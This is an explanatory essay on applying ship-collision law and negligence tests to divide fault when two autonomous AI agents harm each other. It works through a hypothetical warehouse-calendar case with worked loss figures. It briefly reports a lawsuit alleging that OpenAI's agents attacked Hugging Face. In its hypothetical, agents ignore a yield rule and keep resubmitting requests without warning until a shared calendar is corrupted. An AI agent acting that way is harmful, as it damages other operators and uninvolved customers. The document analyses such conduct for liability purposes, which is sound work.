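# Apportioning fault when two autonomous AI agents harm each other

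## What ship collision law offers for disputes between AI agents

Apportioning fault means deciding how much of a loss each party should bear when more than one may have contributed to it. Admiralty courts, which hear disputes over ships, have done this for centuries for collisions between crewed vessels. Uncrewed vessels have now begun to collide with each other too. In July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were working on the software glitch, a second uncrewed boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, named the builders as two American rivals, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Based on the identification in The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), the stalled boat was probably Saronic's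 and the one that hit it BlackSea's.

Public accounts of the cause differ. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that it was a combination of software failures and human error, and mentioned communication breakdowns between onboard systems and external autonomy software. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) mentions only software glitches. After the crash, the Pentagon paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the Navy's drone boats. So those who might be at fault include two boatbuilders, a software supplier and the Navy's own staff.

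An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with little or no human direction. Its operator is the person or company that puts it to work and for whom it acts. Its developer is the company that built the model or system it runs on. By these definitions, the Navy was, or nearly was, the operator of both boats, so the crash is an imperfect example of a dispute between strangers.

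A better fit is a smaller accident in West Hollywood on 27 December 2024, when a Waymo robotaxi and a Serve Robotics delivery robot collided at an intersection. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 881*, the delivery robot had paused at the kerb and then driven into the turning lane just as the car arrived. The database reproduces a report in which Waymo's spokesperson said the car braked hard and made contact at 4 miles per hour. Neither machine was damaged, so it mattered little which was at fault.

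No court is known to have divided fault between two AI agents as of early December 2026, and the law that would apply is unsettled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the White House wants lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that US law covers harm by rogue agents. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported that the AI developer Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

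Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence of anyone else's comparative fault, including that of the other agent's operator.

### Harm that runs both ways

Much of the current argument about AI liability concerns harm to bystanders. In September 2026 a public interest law group sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The alleged harm runs in one direction, from OpenAI's agents to others, and the dispute is over whether OpenAI must pay for it.

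When two AI agents harm each other, each operator has suffered a loss and may have contributed to both losses. The principle that whoever causes harm should pay for it is then little help, because it applies to both operators. The claimant's own conduct, often a minor issue when a bystander sues, also matters as much as the defendant's.

Leaving each side to carry its own loss favours the side with less to lose. The 1860 Encyclopaedia Britannica article *Collision* quotes the eighteenth-century French jurist Valin, who argued that if every ship bore her own damage, the captains of big ships would no longer be afraid of running into much weaker ones. By analogy, an operator with little at stake in a shared booking system would have little reason to stop its agent from disrupting other agents' bookings.

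Writers on AI liability have also begun to propose shared fault, though often among those responsible for a single agent. *Acting with AI* (2026), for example, rejects the habit of blaming either the user who gave the instruction or the company that built the system, and points out that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has long had ways of spreading liability over several parties. But it covers the planning between a person and that person's agent. Ship collision law is worth borrowing from because it deals with two parties who are strangers to each other.

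### The four outcomes

In 1815 a large American ship, the Woodrop-Sims, sank a much smaller vessel, the Industry, in the English Channel. Sir William Scott, later Lord Stowell, held the American ship liable. In a two-page judgment, recounted in a *Book Review* in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly, he reduced the law of collision to four possible outcomes. The *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law*, concluded in Brussels in 1910 and available in full from the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, keeps these outcomes with one large change. It still governs liability for ship collisions in most maritime states, though not in the United States.

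| Who was at fault | The Woodrop-Sims (1815) | 1910 Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ship | Each side bears its own loss | The same, also where the cause remains in doubt (Article 2) |
| Both ships | The two sides split the loss in half | Each side bears a share in proportion to its fault; equal shares if the faults are equal or nobody can establish their degree (Article 4) |
| Only the claimant's ship | The claimant recovers nothing | The same (Article 3) |
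| Only the defendant's ship | The claimant recovers everything | The same (Article 3) |

The change is in the second row. Scott used the word "apportioned", which Legal Wires' *Navigating without a Helmsman vis-à-vis liability for Maritime autonomous surface ships* takes to mean divided by degree of fault. Courts of the time, however, split the loss equally. The 1860 article on collision defended equal division as second-best. It argued that judges should ideally measure each side's neglect, but usually couldn't because the events were so obscure and the witnesses so contradictory. That argument is weaker for software agents if both sides have kept proper logs.

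Under the Convention, each ship at fault pays an outsider only its own share of property damage. For death or injury, the outsider may claim the whole amount from either ship, which can then recover the excess over its share from the other. A ship is liable for its pilot's fault even if the law required it to take a pilot. Article 6 abolishes legal presumptions of fault, so a claimant has to prove it. Claims for damages expire after two years. Each master must also, as far as possible, tell the other the ship's name and port. An equivalent duty could apply to AI agents that meet online without knowing whose they are. The Convention excludes warships and government ships used exclusively for public service, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Navy's test boats even in a country that applies it.

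Article 13 matters most for digital harm. It extends the rules to damage that one vessel does to another, or to goods or people on board either of them, by carrying out a manoeuvre, failing to carry one out or breaking the regulations, "even if no collision had actually taken place". If a ship that should have kept clear holds her course, and another runs aground while swerving to avoid her, the first ship may still be liable. Software agents also harm each other without physical contact, through what they do, or fail to do, to something both are using. Article 13 covers only vessels, so no court could apply it directly to a booking system. But the scheme never required physical impact, so the absence of impact between software agents is not a valid objection to the analogy.

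### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

The Convention's rules are settled law for the ships it covers, but they do not bind software agents, so applying them to agents is reasoning by analogy.

The basic situation in ship collisions carries over well to AI agents. Ships have different owners, make their own voyages through the same water and have no common commander. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) defines a multi-agent system in similar terms, as two or more autonomous agents that decide independently, may hold private information, and affect each other through messages or by changing a shared environment. It adds that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. An agent's clean test record is therefore weak evidence of what happened when it met another agent, even if its operator produces that record in a dispute.

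The water that ships share corresponds fairly exactly to the environment in which AI agents act. *Position* (2026), a paper on conflicts among agents, distinguishes the state of the environment, which any agent can change, from an agent's local state, such as its reasoning, which only that agent can change directly. The environment includes a shared file system and a mailbox to which other agents can write, and it would also include a booking calendar.

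Because the agents have no common commander, the usual engineering fixes are unavailable. According to *CoAgent* (2026), current systems of agents built on large language models prevent conflicts by running one agent at a time, dividing the shared material among the agents in advance, or giving each agent a copy and merging the copies at the end. Each method requires someone with authority over all the agents or over whatever they share. When two companies' agents meet on a platform that doesn't exercise such authority, conflicts have to be managed through rules of conduct and liability for breaking them.

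AI agents can't detect each other as dependably as ships can, since ships have hulls and lights that a lookout can see. *CoAgent* cites an audit of more than 200 records of multi-agent runs in which over a third of the failures came from misalignment between agents, including cases where agents worked on the same resource unaware of each other. An agent can hardly be at fault for not yielding to something it had no means of detecting, although its operator may be at fault for deploying it without those means.

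The geometric rules of ship collision law don't carry over to AI agents. Under the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, a ship's duty to give way depends on its position relative to the other ship. When two vessels cross, for example, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear, as *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Agents working on a calendar have no such relative position, so a rule for software must depend on something else, such as the order in which requests arrived. The COLREGs also deal with ships in pairs and have no explicit rule for three or more, a gap that *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) attempts to fill for ships. Conflicts among many agents at once may be common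 on a busy platform.

A duty to act early assumes there is time to act. Large ships usually approach each other over minutes, but software can go from first conflict to damage in less than a second. Agents built on language models are slower because they typically reason between actions, but they may still not have enough time to respond. If neither agent had time, an adjudicator (whoever decides the dispute, whether a judge, an insurer or the platform) has to examine how people designed the agents and set them up.

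AI agents also lack trained crews. Legal Wires' article on autonomous ships argues that all four of Scott's outcomes assume a human actor whose conduct a court can measure against a standard, and concludes that liability based on fault is structurally unsuited to ships that steer themselves. The rules also depend on human judgement. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition; experienced mariners supply one from training and custom, and software has no such custom yet. These are serious objections to asking what an agent was thinking, but weaker ones to asking what it did and when, which a good log can settle, or what its operator and developer did beforehand, since courts routinely judge the conduct of people and companies.

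### The dock-slot case

In a hypothetical dispute, a retailer's Agent A and a haulier's Agent B both book unloading slots in a shared warehouse calendar. Under the calendar's rules, the later of two conflicting requests gives way. Agent A made the later request.

At 14:00 both agents detect the conflict, but Agent A does not pause. By 14:03 Agent B has enough information to tell that Agent A isn't yielding, but it sends no warning and keeps resubmitting its own request. At 14:06 the calendar is corrupted. The retailer that operates Agent A loses $900,000, the haulier that operates Agent B loses $300,000, and a customer who did nothing wrong loses $200,000.

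The mechanism is realistic. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a similar failure, which it calls a structural race condition. Two agents read the same version of a shared record, and each prepares a change that would be valid alone. Each then saves its change without checking whether the record is still the same, and one change silently overwrites the other. According to the paper, several popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) have no rules about which agent may write to a shared natural-language record. The dock-slot case differs in a way that matters for fault, because both agents detected the conflict six minutes before the damage and had time to change course. This makes it an encounter in the full sense, a situation in which two agents' planned actions will conflict unless at least one of them changes course.

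A good deal of money depends on which of the four outcomes applies. The figures below apply the Convention's scheme by analogy, with the customer in the position of an owner of cargo on board. They leave out any contract or legal cap that might limit what an operator owes.

| Finding | Retailer bears | Haulier bears | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent's side at fault | $900,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
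| Only Agent A's side at fault | $1,400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Only Agent B's side at fault | $0 | $1,400,000 | $0 |
| Both sides at fault | A share of $1,400,000 | The rest | $0 |

On these facts, the retailer will stress that Agent B kept resubmitting without a warning, and the haulier will stress that Agent A should have given way in the first place. Both are right about what happened, so the outcome in the last row is likely, but an adjudicator still has to justify it.

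The adjudicator first identifies the rule that applied and which agent had to yield under it, then considers whether each agent took reasonable care given what it could detect at the time. The next step is to decide which failures to follow a rule or take reasonable care caused the loss. If both sides' failures did, the adjudicator sets percentages of fault and works out who pays whom. If nobody can prove any fault, each side bears its own losses. Finally, the adjudicator may need to divide an agent's share among its developer, operator and user.

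## Deciding which agent had to give way

For ships, the international collision regulations (COLREGs) determine which ship had to give way. They are binding law, and NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026) prints the current text next to the slightly different rules for American inland waters. A court applies them in roughly the order a navigator would. It first asks whether each ship kept a proper look-out and whether there was a risk of collision, then what kind of encounter it was, and finally whether each ship did what its role required. An adjudicator can follow the same order in a dispute between agents.

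The platform's own rules should come first. Rule 1(b) of the COLREGs allows a harbour or other authority to make special rules for its own waters, so long as they stay as close as possible to the international ones. By analogy, the warehouse calendar's rule that the agent with the later request gives way takes precedence. The COLREGs then fill the gaps in that rule, which doesn't cover how soon the later agent must yield or what the earlier agent should do if it doesn't.

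### Look-out and risk of collision

Rule 5 requires every ship to keep a proper look-out at all times, by sight, hearing and whatever other means suit the conditions. Under Rule 7 it must also determine whether there is a risk of collision, and if in doubt it must assume that there is. The classic test uses the bearing, the compass direction from one ship to the other. If the bearing of an approaching ship barely changes, the rules treat the ships as at risk of colliding. There can still be a risk when the bearing changes, particularly at close range or near a very large ship. Rule 7 also forbids assumptions based on scanty information.

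Two crews neglected all this off Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, one night in February 2015. The container ship Ever Smart was leaving the port's dredged channel while the tanker Alexandra 1 waited outside for a pilot. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)* (2021), the ships were visible to each other for about 23 minutes before they collided, on a steady bearing throughout. Jackson recounts in *The Application of the Collision Regulations* (2022) that Ever Smart's crew noticed the tanker only moments before impact. The tanker's master had overheard port control telling a tug to pass a mile behind, and wrongly assumed that the message was for Ever Smart. Nautilus Federation's *Evergreen appeal win* adds that Ever Smart's radar plotting aid was tracking the pilot's launch the whole time. An AI agent would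 make the tanker master's mistake if it read a message meant for another agent and treated it as a promise to yield.

Navigators can also calculate the risk. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) describes the two usual measures: the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) and the distance between the ships at that point (DCPA). Let $\mathbf{p}$ be ship B's position relative to ship A, and $\mathbf{v}$ its velocity relative to A. If neither ship changes course or speed, the distance between them after time $t$ is $|\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{v}t|$. That distance is smallest when

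$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad \text{DCPA} = |\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{v}\,\text{TCPA}|.$$

A negative TCPA means that the ships are already moving apart, so they will never be closer than they are now. (If both move at the same velocity, $\mathbf{v}$ is zero and the distance stays the same.) *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (2026) proves that ships moving apart breach a chosen safety distance only if they are already within it, and that ships closing on each other will breach it exactly when the DCPA is no larger than that distance. The paper adds that planning software often looks ahead only a fixed time, so that it doesn't react too soon to conflicts far in the future.

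Suppose ship A heads north at 12 knots (nautical miles an hour). Ship B, 4 miles east and 4 miles north of A, heads west at 12 knots. If we write east first and north second, $\mathbf{p} = (4, 4)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (-12, 0) - (0, 12) = (-12, -12)$. Then $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v} = -96$ and $|\mathbf{v}|^2 = 288$, so the TCPA is 96/288 of an hour, or 20 minutes. The DCPA is zero, so the ships will collide if neither acts. The bearing test also predicts a collision, because B lies exactly north-east of A both at the start and after ten minutes, when each ship is 2 miles from the meeting point.

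Under Rule 8, a ship should respond to the risk with positive action in ample time, and any change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship to notice readily. The example shows why a string of small changes is bad practice. The distances below assume that A slows down instantly, which no real ship can do.

| What ship A does | Closest distance to ship B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 miles |
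| Slows to 11 knots at once | 0.25 miles |
| Slows to 6 knots at once | 1.8 miles |
| Slows to 6 knots after 10 minutes | 0.9 miles |
| Slows to 6 knots after 15 minutes | 0.45 miles |

Slowing by one knot avoids the collision, but only by a quarter of a mile, and B's crew would struggle to tell that A had done anything. Halving the speed works well if A does it at once, but each minute of delay reduces the margin.

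The formulas don't apply to software agents, but the two quantities have rough counterparts in how long the agents have before their actions take effect and how far those actions overlap.

### Overtaking, head-on and crossing

When two ships can see each other, their duties depend on how they are approaching. Rule 13, which covers overtaking, comes first. A ship must keep clear if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind a line straight out from the other ship's side. This duty lasts until it is finally past, even if the angle between them changes. A ship that is unsure whether it is overtaking must assume that it is.

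Under Rule 14, two power-driven ships that meet head-on must both turn to starboard, so that they pass port side to port side. Neither is the stand-on party. Here too, a ship in doubt must assume that the rule applies. Under Rule 15, the starboard rule for crossing ships, the ship keeping clear should also avoid passing in front of the other if it can. In the example, B is 45 degrees off A's starboard bow and A is 45 degrees off B's port bow, so A must give way. It could properly do so by slowing down to let B cross ahead.

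Two crews that read the same encounter differently can turn their ships into each other. Quadrant Chambers' *Avoiding a Head-On Collision* (2025) notes that the leading commentaries had long warned of this danger where ships meet on opposite courses or cross at a fine angle. The bulk carriers Kiveli and Afina I collided this way off southern Greece on 13 March 2021. Kiveli turned to port and Afina I to starboard, and Kiveli's bow became embedded in the other ship's cargo hold, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Monford Management Limited v Afina Navigation Limited* (2026). The trial judge found that the encounter was head-on. Foxton's *KIVELI & AFINA I* (2026) records that the judge put most of the fault on Kiveli.

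The Court of Appeal first dealt directly with the meaning of Rule 14 in March 2026. Quadrant Chambers' *Head on or crossing situation* (2026) explains that an encounter can be head-on even if a ship can't see both of the other's sidelights, and that Rule 14 takes precedence over Rule 15. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Kiveli collision with Afina I* reports that the court also rejected the argument by Kiveli's owners that the encounter had changed from head-on to crossing partway through. That part of the ruling is useful for software because agents can change the details of a request far more easily than a ship can change its position.

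The starboard rule applies only between power-driven ships. For other encounters, Rule 18 ranks vessels roughly by how hard it is for them to get out of the way. A power-driven ship keeps clear of a sailing vessel, both keep clear of one engaged in fishing, and all three keep clear of a vessel that cannot manoeuvre properly because of its work or because something has gone wrong. The overtaking rule overrides this ranking, so a yacht overtaking a tanker must keep clear of it.

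By analogy, an agent that has lost access to its tools halfway through a booking deserves extra room from the other agents, but they can give it only if they know about the failure. Norton Rose Fulbright (2020) pointed out that an autonomous ship with a complete electrical failure might be unable to signal that it was out of control, whereas a human master could still use a satellite phone or hoist two black balls up the mast.

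Rule 19 applies to ships that are not in sight of one another in or near poor visibility, and it gives neither ship priority as the stand-on party. Each must go at a safe speed. A ship that detects another by radar alone must judge the risk and take avoiding action in ample time, and it generally shouldn't turn to port for a ship ahead. "In sight" means visible to the eye, so an autonomous ship whose infrared camera detects a vessel through fog is still under Rule 19. Norton Rose Fulbright concluded that the ship's software would have to account for the limits of human eyesight.

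Rule 19 may fit many software conflicts better than the crossing rule does. Two agents might each receive an error message showing that something else has requested the same slot, without seeing the other's request. By analogy, both should then slow down, and neither can defend itself by claiming priority.

### Holding course, then acting

Once the roles are clear, Rule 16 requires the give-way ship to take early and substantial action to keep well clear. The stand-on ship's duties under Rule 17 change as the danger grows:

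- **Must hold.** It keeps its course and speed, so that the other ship can plan around it.
- **May act.** It may manoeuvre to avoid a collision as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship isn't taking appropriate action.
- **Must act.** Once the ships are so close that the give-way ship can no longer prevent the collision alone, the stand-on ship must do whatever will best help to avoid it.

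The middle stage was new in 1972. Under the 1960 rules, the stand-on ship had to keep its course and speed until it was required to act. *Some Comments on the Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea 1972*, an early critique, argued that the change "virtually abolishes the Stand-on Rule". The worry is reasonable, because if the stand-on ship may change course or speed early, the give-way ship can no longer be sure where it will be. Rule 17 reduces this risk by requiring a stand-on ship that acts early in a crossing encounter not to turn to port for a ship on its own port side, if it can avoid it. The give-way ship will often be turning to starboard, so a port turn could bring them together. The give-way ship's duty to keep clear continues throughout.

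The rules don't give a time or distance at which "must act" begins. Gard's *What are the duties of a stand-on vessel?* (2019) cites a Nautical Institute guide that recommends the time it takes to travel six ship lengths, which is about three minutes for a 250-metre ship at 16 knots. Gard, a marine insurer, warns that this may leave too little margin. If ship B in the example were 250 metres long, it would take about four minutes to travel six lengths at 12 knots, so under that guide it would have to act by about the sixteenth minute.

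Ships also have to signal. Under Rule 34, one short blast on the whistle means that a ship is turning to starboard, two that it is turning to port, and three that it is running its engines astern. A ship that doesn't understand what the other is doing, or doubts that it is doing enough, must immediately give at least five short and rapid blasts. In American inland waters, a ship instead gives one or two blasts to propose how to pass, and the other ship repeats the signal to agree.

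Rule 2 applies in addition to all the others. It holds ships and their owners, masters and crews responsible for neglecting the rules or any precaution required by ordinary seamanship or the special circumstances. It also provides for departures from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. A stand-on ship therefore isn't excused just because it held its course until the crash.

### When two rules conflict

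The owners of Ever Smart and the tanker Alexandra 1 disagreed about which rules governed the approach. Ever Smart's owners argued that the tanker had to keep clear under the crossing rules because Ever Smart was on its starboard side. The High Court and the Court of Appeal rejected this argument. They thought the crossing rules were displaced for a ship preparing to enter a narrow channel by Rule 9, which requires ships in the channel to keep to its starboard side. They also thought the crossing rules couldn't apply because the tanker, drifting about at the channel's mouth, was not on a steady course.

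The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on both points. The crossing rules do not mention a steady course, and the court saw good practical reasons not to add that requirement. A ship waiting for a pilot may keep changing course and still approach another on a steady bearing. Another ship's exact course is also hard to judge by eye, while almost any vessel can take a compass bearing. Without the crossing rules, the two ships would have had to rely on general good seamanship alone, and the court thought it inherently safer for each to know which must keep clear than for both to improvise.

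On the conflict itself, the court started from the principle that a ship must obey both rules if it reasonably can. Only a compelling necessity displaces the crossing rules where the text doesn't do so expressly. Jackson sets out how the court sorted ships near a channel entrance:

| What the approaching ship is doing | Do the crossing rules apply? |
|---|---|
| Passing the entrance on its way elsewhere | Yes |
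| Waiting to enter | Yes |
| On its final approach, lining up with its starboard side of the channel | No |

A ship lining up to enter a channel has to steer for the correct side of it, which could conflict with a duty to manoeuvre for a crossing ship. Alexandra 1 was still waiting, so it faced no such conflict. It had to give way, and the case went back to the Admiralty Court, which raised its share of the fault.

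The ruling has critics. Sir Nigel Teare, the judge who first tried the case and heard it again after the ruling, called the "compelling necessity" test novel. Jackson thinks the Supreme Court got both answers right but misread an older case, *The Alcoa Rambler*. For anyone programming a ship, though, the ruling is a clear improvement, because a steady bearing is much easier to measure than a constant course. Before the ruling, Norton Rose Fulbright had asked how much a vessel's course could vary before software should stop treating it as constant, and doubted that two autonomous ships could have worked out their duties on the facts of this case.

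The Supreme Court's approach also suits a platform with overlapping rules. Suppose the warehouse calendar had a second rule giving perishable goods the next free slot, and Agent A was booking for a load of fish. The retailer might argue that this rule excused Agent A from yielding. The adjudicator should then ask, by analogy, whether Agent A could have obeyed both rules. If it could have given up the disputed slot and taken the next one, it still had to yield.

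### The roles in the dock-slot case

Agent A had to give way under the calendar's own rule because it made the later request. Both agents detected the conflict at 14:00, so look-out and risk are not in question from then on. Rules 16, 17 and 34 apply by analogy to the rest of the timeline.

| Time | Agent A (give-way) | Agent B (stand-on) |
|---|---|---|
| From 14:00 | Must withdraw or move its request | Must hold: leaves its request as it is |
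| From 14:03 | Still must yield | May act, and must warn |
| Soon after 14:03 | Still must yield | Must act to prevent the damage |

Agent A clearly breached its duty. It didn't pause at all, so nobody needs to decide how early or substantial its action should have been.

Until 14:03, Agent B was right to keep its request in place. It is debatable whether resubmitting that request counts as keeping course and speed. Repeating it at a steady rate that Agent A could predict might count, but repeating it faster and faster would be more like speeding up. From 14:03, Agent B was free to move to another slot, but it breached nothing by staying, because Rule 17 permits a move at this stage but does not require one. Rule 34 does require a warning, the doubt signal, so Agent B's silence at 14:03 is, by analogy, its first clear failure.

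Under Rule 17, Agent B "must act" once Agent A can no longer prevent the damage alone. When that happens depends on how long the calendar takes to process a withdrawal. If it takes two minutes, Agent A's last chance to save the calendar by itself was 14:04. From then on, Agent B had to do whatever would help most, and the obvious step was to stop resubmitting. If it takes a tenth of a second, a literal reading of Rule 17 would let Agent B continue until almost 14:06, which would be strange because it had known for nearly three minutes that Agent A wasn't yielding. Rule 2 gives a better answer, because ordinary care would have required Agent B to stop well before the last instant.

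Under maritime rules, roles stay fixed once an encounter has begun, so an overtaking ship remains one until it is past and clear. By the same reasoning, Agent B kept the priority of its first request when it resubmitted, and Agent A couldn't have improved its own position by cancelling and starting again. The retailer could still argue that each resubmission was a new request, later than Agent A's, which made Agent B the give-way party, but Kiveli's owners failed with a similar argument about a head-on encounter.

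### Where the rules run out

Timing is easy to judge in the dock-slot case because Agent A never yielded. Had it withdrawn at 14:04, the adjudicator would have had to decide whether that was in "ample time". The COLREGs give no figure for that or for "substantial" action. English courts handle such vague terms by sitting with nautical assessors, experienced mariners whose advice they hear but need not follow. Software engineers could advise on disputes between agents in the same way. The adjudicator could also check the platform's records for how long agents normally take to resolve a calendar conflict. If they normally do so within 30 seconds, four minutes is late. The other agent's response time also matters, since yielding two seconds before the damage doesn't help an agent that needs 20 seconds to respond.

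The rules will remain somewhat vague. Norton Rose Fulbright argued that redrafting could not give conclusive meaning to phrases such as "the ordinary practice of seamen", and that designers can't list in advance every situation in which it is best to break a rule.

Encounters between three or more ships are harder because no rule covers them. A ship with one vessel to starboard and another to port may have to give way to the first while holding its course for the second. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* gives each vessel three scores against every other vessel, one for collision, one for its give-way duty and one for its stand-on duty. The scores show when duties conflict, but someone still has to decide which duty matters more.

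The starboard rule can be circular. If three ships converge on one point from evenly spaced directions, each has another on its starboard side, so each must give way to one ship and stand on for the other. A rule based on order of arrival avoids this. The second of three requests yields to the first and holds against the third, but the first doesn't have to yield to either.

But order of arrival also has a weakness, because an agent may know only when it sent its own request, not when the other agent's request reached the calendar. Clocks differ, and a message sent first can arrive second. Two ships in sight of each other, by contrast, can usually both work out from what they see which one must give way. The adjudicator has no ruling on this to follow and can only reason by analogy.

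In *The Alcoa Rambler* (1949), the ship that would have had to give way couldn't take bearings of the other, which was hidden behind anchored vessels until the last moment. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire and Commonwealth, held that the crossing rules did not apply. An agent that has no means of learning that its request was the later one is in a similar position. The calendar's log may show the true order afterwards, but the adjudicator should ask what each agent could have found out at the time. The retailer can therefore argue that Agent A had no duty to yield as the later party, but only if the calendar didn't display the time of each request.

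Not knowing which agent came first wouldn't excuse either one for carrying on. The COLREGs require a ship that can't tell whether it is overtaking another to assume that it is and keep clear. By analogy, an agent that can't tell whether it came first should act as if it came second. If both agents do this, the calendar slot may stay empty for a few minutes, but that does far less harm than a corrupted calendar.

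## Judging whether each agent took reasonable care

A ship can follow every steering rule and still be at fault, because Rule 2 also requires the precautions of ordinary seamanship. Carey (2023), in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels*, explains that this standard is older than the written rules. Before the mid-nineteenth century, English Admiralty judges had only customary standards of care to apply. After written rules were introduced, they relied on good seamanship wherever the rules didn't cover the situation.

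Seamanship can require a ship to break a rule. In 1865 Dr Lushington, then the Admiralty judge, said that "you may depart, and you must depart" from a rule if it is almost certain that following it will cause a collision and breaking it will avoid one. Lord Herschell took a similar view in *The Tasmania* (1890). Carey worries about software that "slavishly follows" the COLREGs even then, and thinks a ship whose system can't navigate as well as a prudent seafarer is probably unseaworthy, meaning unfit for its voyage.

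By analogy, holding the earlier request doesn't settle whether Agent B took reasonable care. Agent A is in a worse position because it broke the calendar's rule. According to the legal publication Lawfare, breaking a safety statute such as a traffic law can by itself prove a lack of reasonable care in American negligence law. The calendar's rule is private, though, and courts usually treat breaking a private standard as evidence rather than proof. The evidence is strong here because nothing in the facts explains why Agent A didn't pause.

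### Two tests from the tugboat cases

Two American decisions about tugs and barges, both written by Judge Learned Hand, shaped negligence law well beyond shipping. The first deals with whether following common practice is a defence.

In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and Hooper were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Four other tows had already taken shelter in the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of a weather forecast. The Montrose and the Hooper missed that forecast, and another that evening predicting worse weather, because their radio receivers weren't working. The receivers belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor checked them.

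In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held tugs liable for lacking working radios, even though only one company on the Atlantic coast regularly fitted its tugs with them. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required. A suitable receiver was cheap and fairly reliable. Tugs towing half a mile of heavy barges also had little power to manoeuvre, so they needed early warning of bad weather more than other vessels did. Hand added that there was no settled custom about radios, so he did not need the broader principle to decide the case.

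*Catastrophic Liability (2025)* uses the decision to argue that AI developers' duty of care should rest on reasonable practice and knowledge of the risks, as well as on industry standards. By analogy, a developer whose agent framework lacks rules about writing to shared records can't excuse the gap just by pointing out that its competitors have the same one. Checking whether a record has changed before overwriting it takes little effort and, like the radio, warns of a danger the agent might otherwise miss.

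The second decision, the Second Circuit's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), deals with how much care is enough. In January 1944 a tug's deckhand and a shipping company's harbourmaster adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a Manhattan pier. The lines gave way, and the barges drifted into a tanker, whose propeller pierced a barge called the Anna C. The barge's attendant, or bargee, had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have found the leak and called two nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat.

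Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability $P$ that the barge would break away, the loss $L$ if it did, and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L.$$

Hand applied the formula without numbers. The court looked at the short January days, the wartime rush and the constant movement of barges, and decided that the owner should have had a bargee on board during daylight working hours. It left open whether one had to be there at night, which custom might decide.

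The result is useful for disputes in which both sides lose something, because it shows that carelessness about one's own property can reduce a claim even when somebody else caused the initial accident. The Anna C's owner recovered in full for the propeller damage, which the bargee couldn't have prevented, but had to bear a third of the further loss from the sinking.

### Should Agent B have paused?

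At 14:03 Agent B could have stopped resubmitting its request. Suppose pausing would have cost the haulier $500 in delay, while continuing carried a 5% chance of corrupting the calendar. If that happened, the two operators would together lose $1.2 million, so the expected loss from continuing was 5% of $1.2 million, or $60,000. By Hand's test, Agent B should have paused, because pausing would have cost less than a hundredth of that expected loss.

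The 5% chance of corruption is the hardest figure to establish, and the adjudicator would need the platform's records of earlier conflicts to estimate it. The estimate has to reflect the risk as it stood at 14:03, regardless of the calendar's failure three minutes later. It could be badly wrong without changing the answer here, because a $500 pause is worth making whenever the chance of corruption is above about 1 in 2,400.

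A pause might also remove only part of the danger, since Agent A was still writing to the calendar. If it cut the chance from 5% to 2.5%, it would save an expected $30,000 rather than $60,000, which is still far more than $500.

Whether an agent took reasonable care can depend on whose losses are counted. The haulier's own loss was $300,000, so an agent that considered only its operator's interests would put the expected loss at $15,000. If pausing cost $20,000, that agent would carry on, even though the expected loss to the two operators together was $60,000. Hand's test includes harm to others, so the adjudicator should use at least the joint figure. Adding the customer's $200,000 loss raises the expected loss to $70,000.

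The same calculation applies to the people who built and deployed the agent. An automatic pause would be worth developing for a single encounter like this one, even if it cost $50,000. Agent B's silence is harder to defend than its failure to pause, because a warning message would have cost almost nothing.

### A reasonable human, machine or product

Both tests need a careful party for comparison. For a crewed ship, that party is a prudent mariner. The law is unsettled for AI agents, and *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes different tort approaches for different kinds of AI harm.

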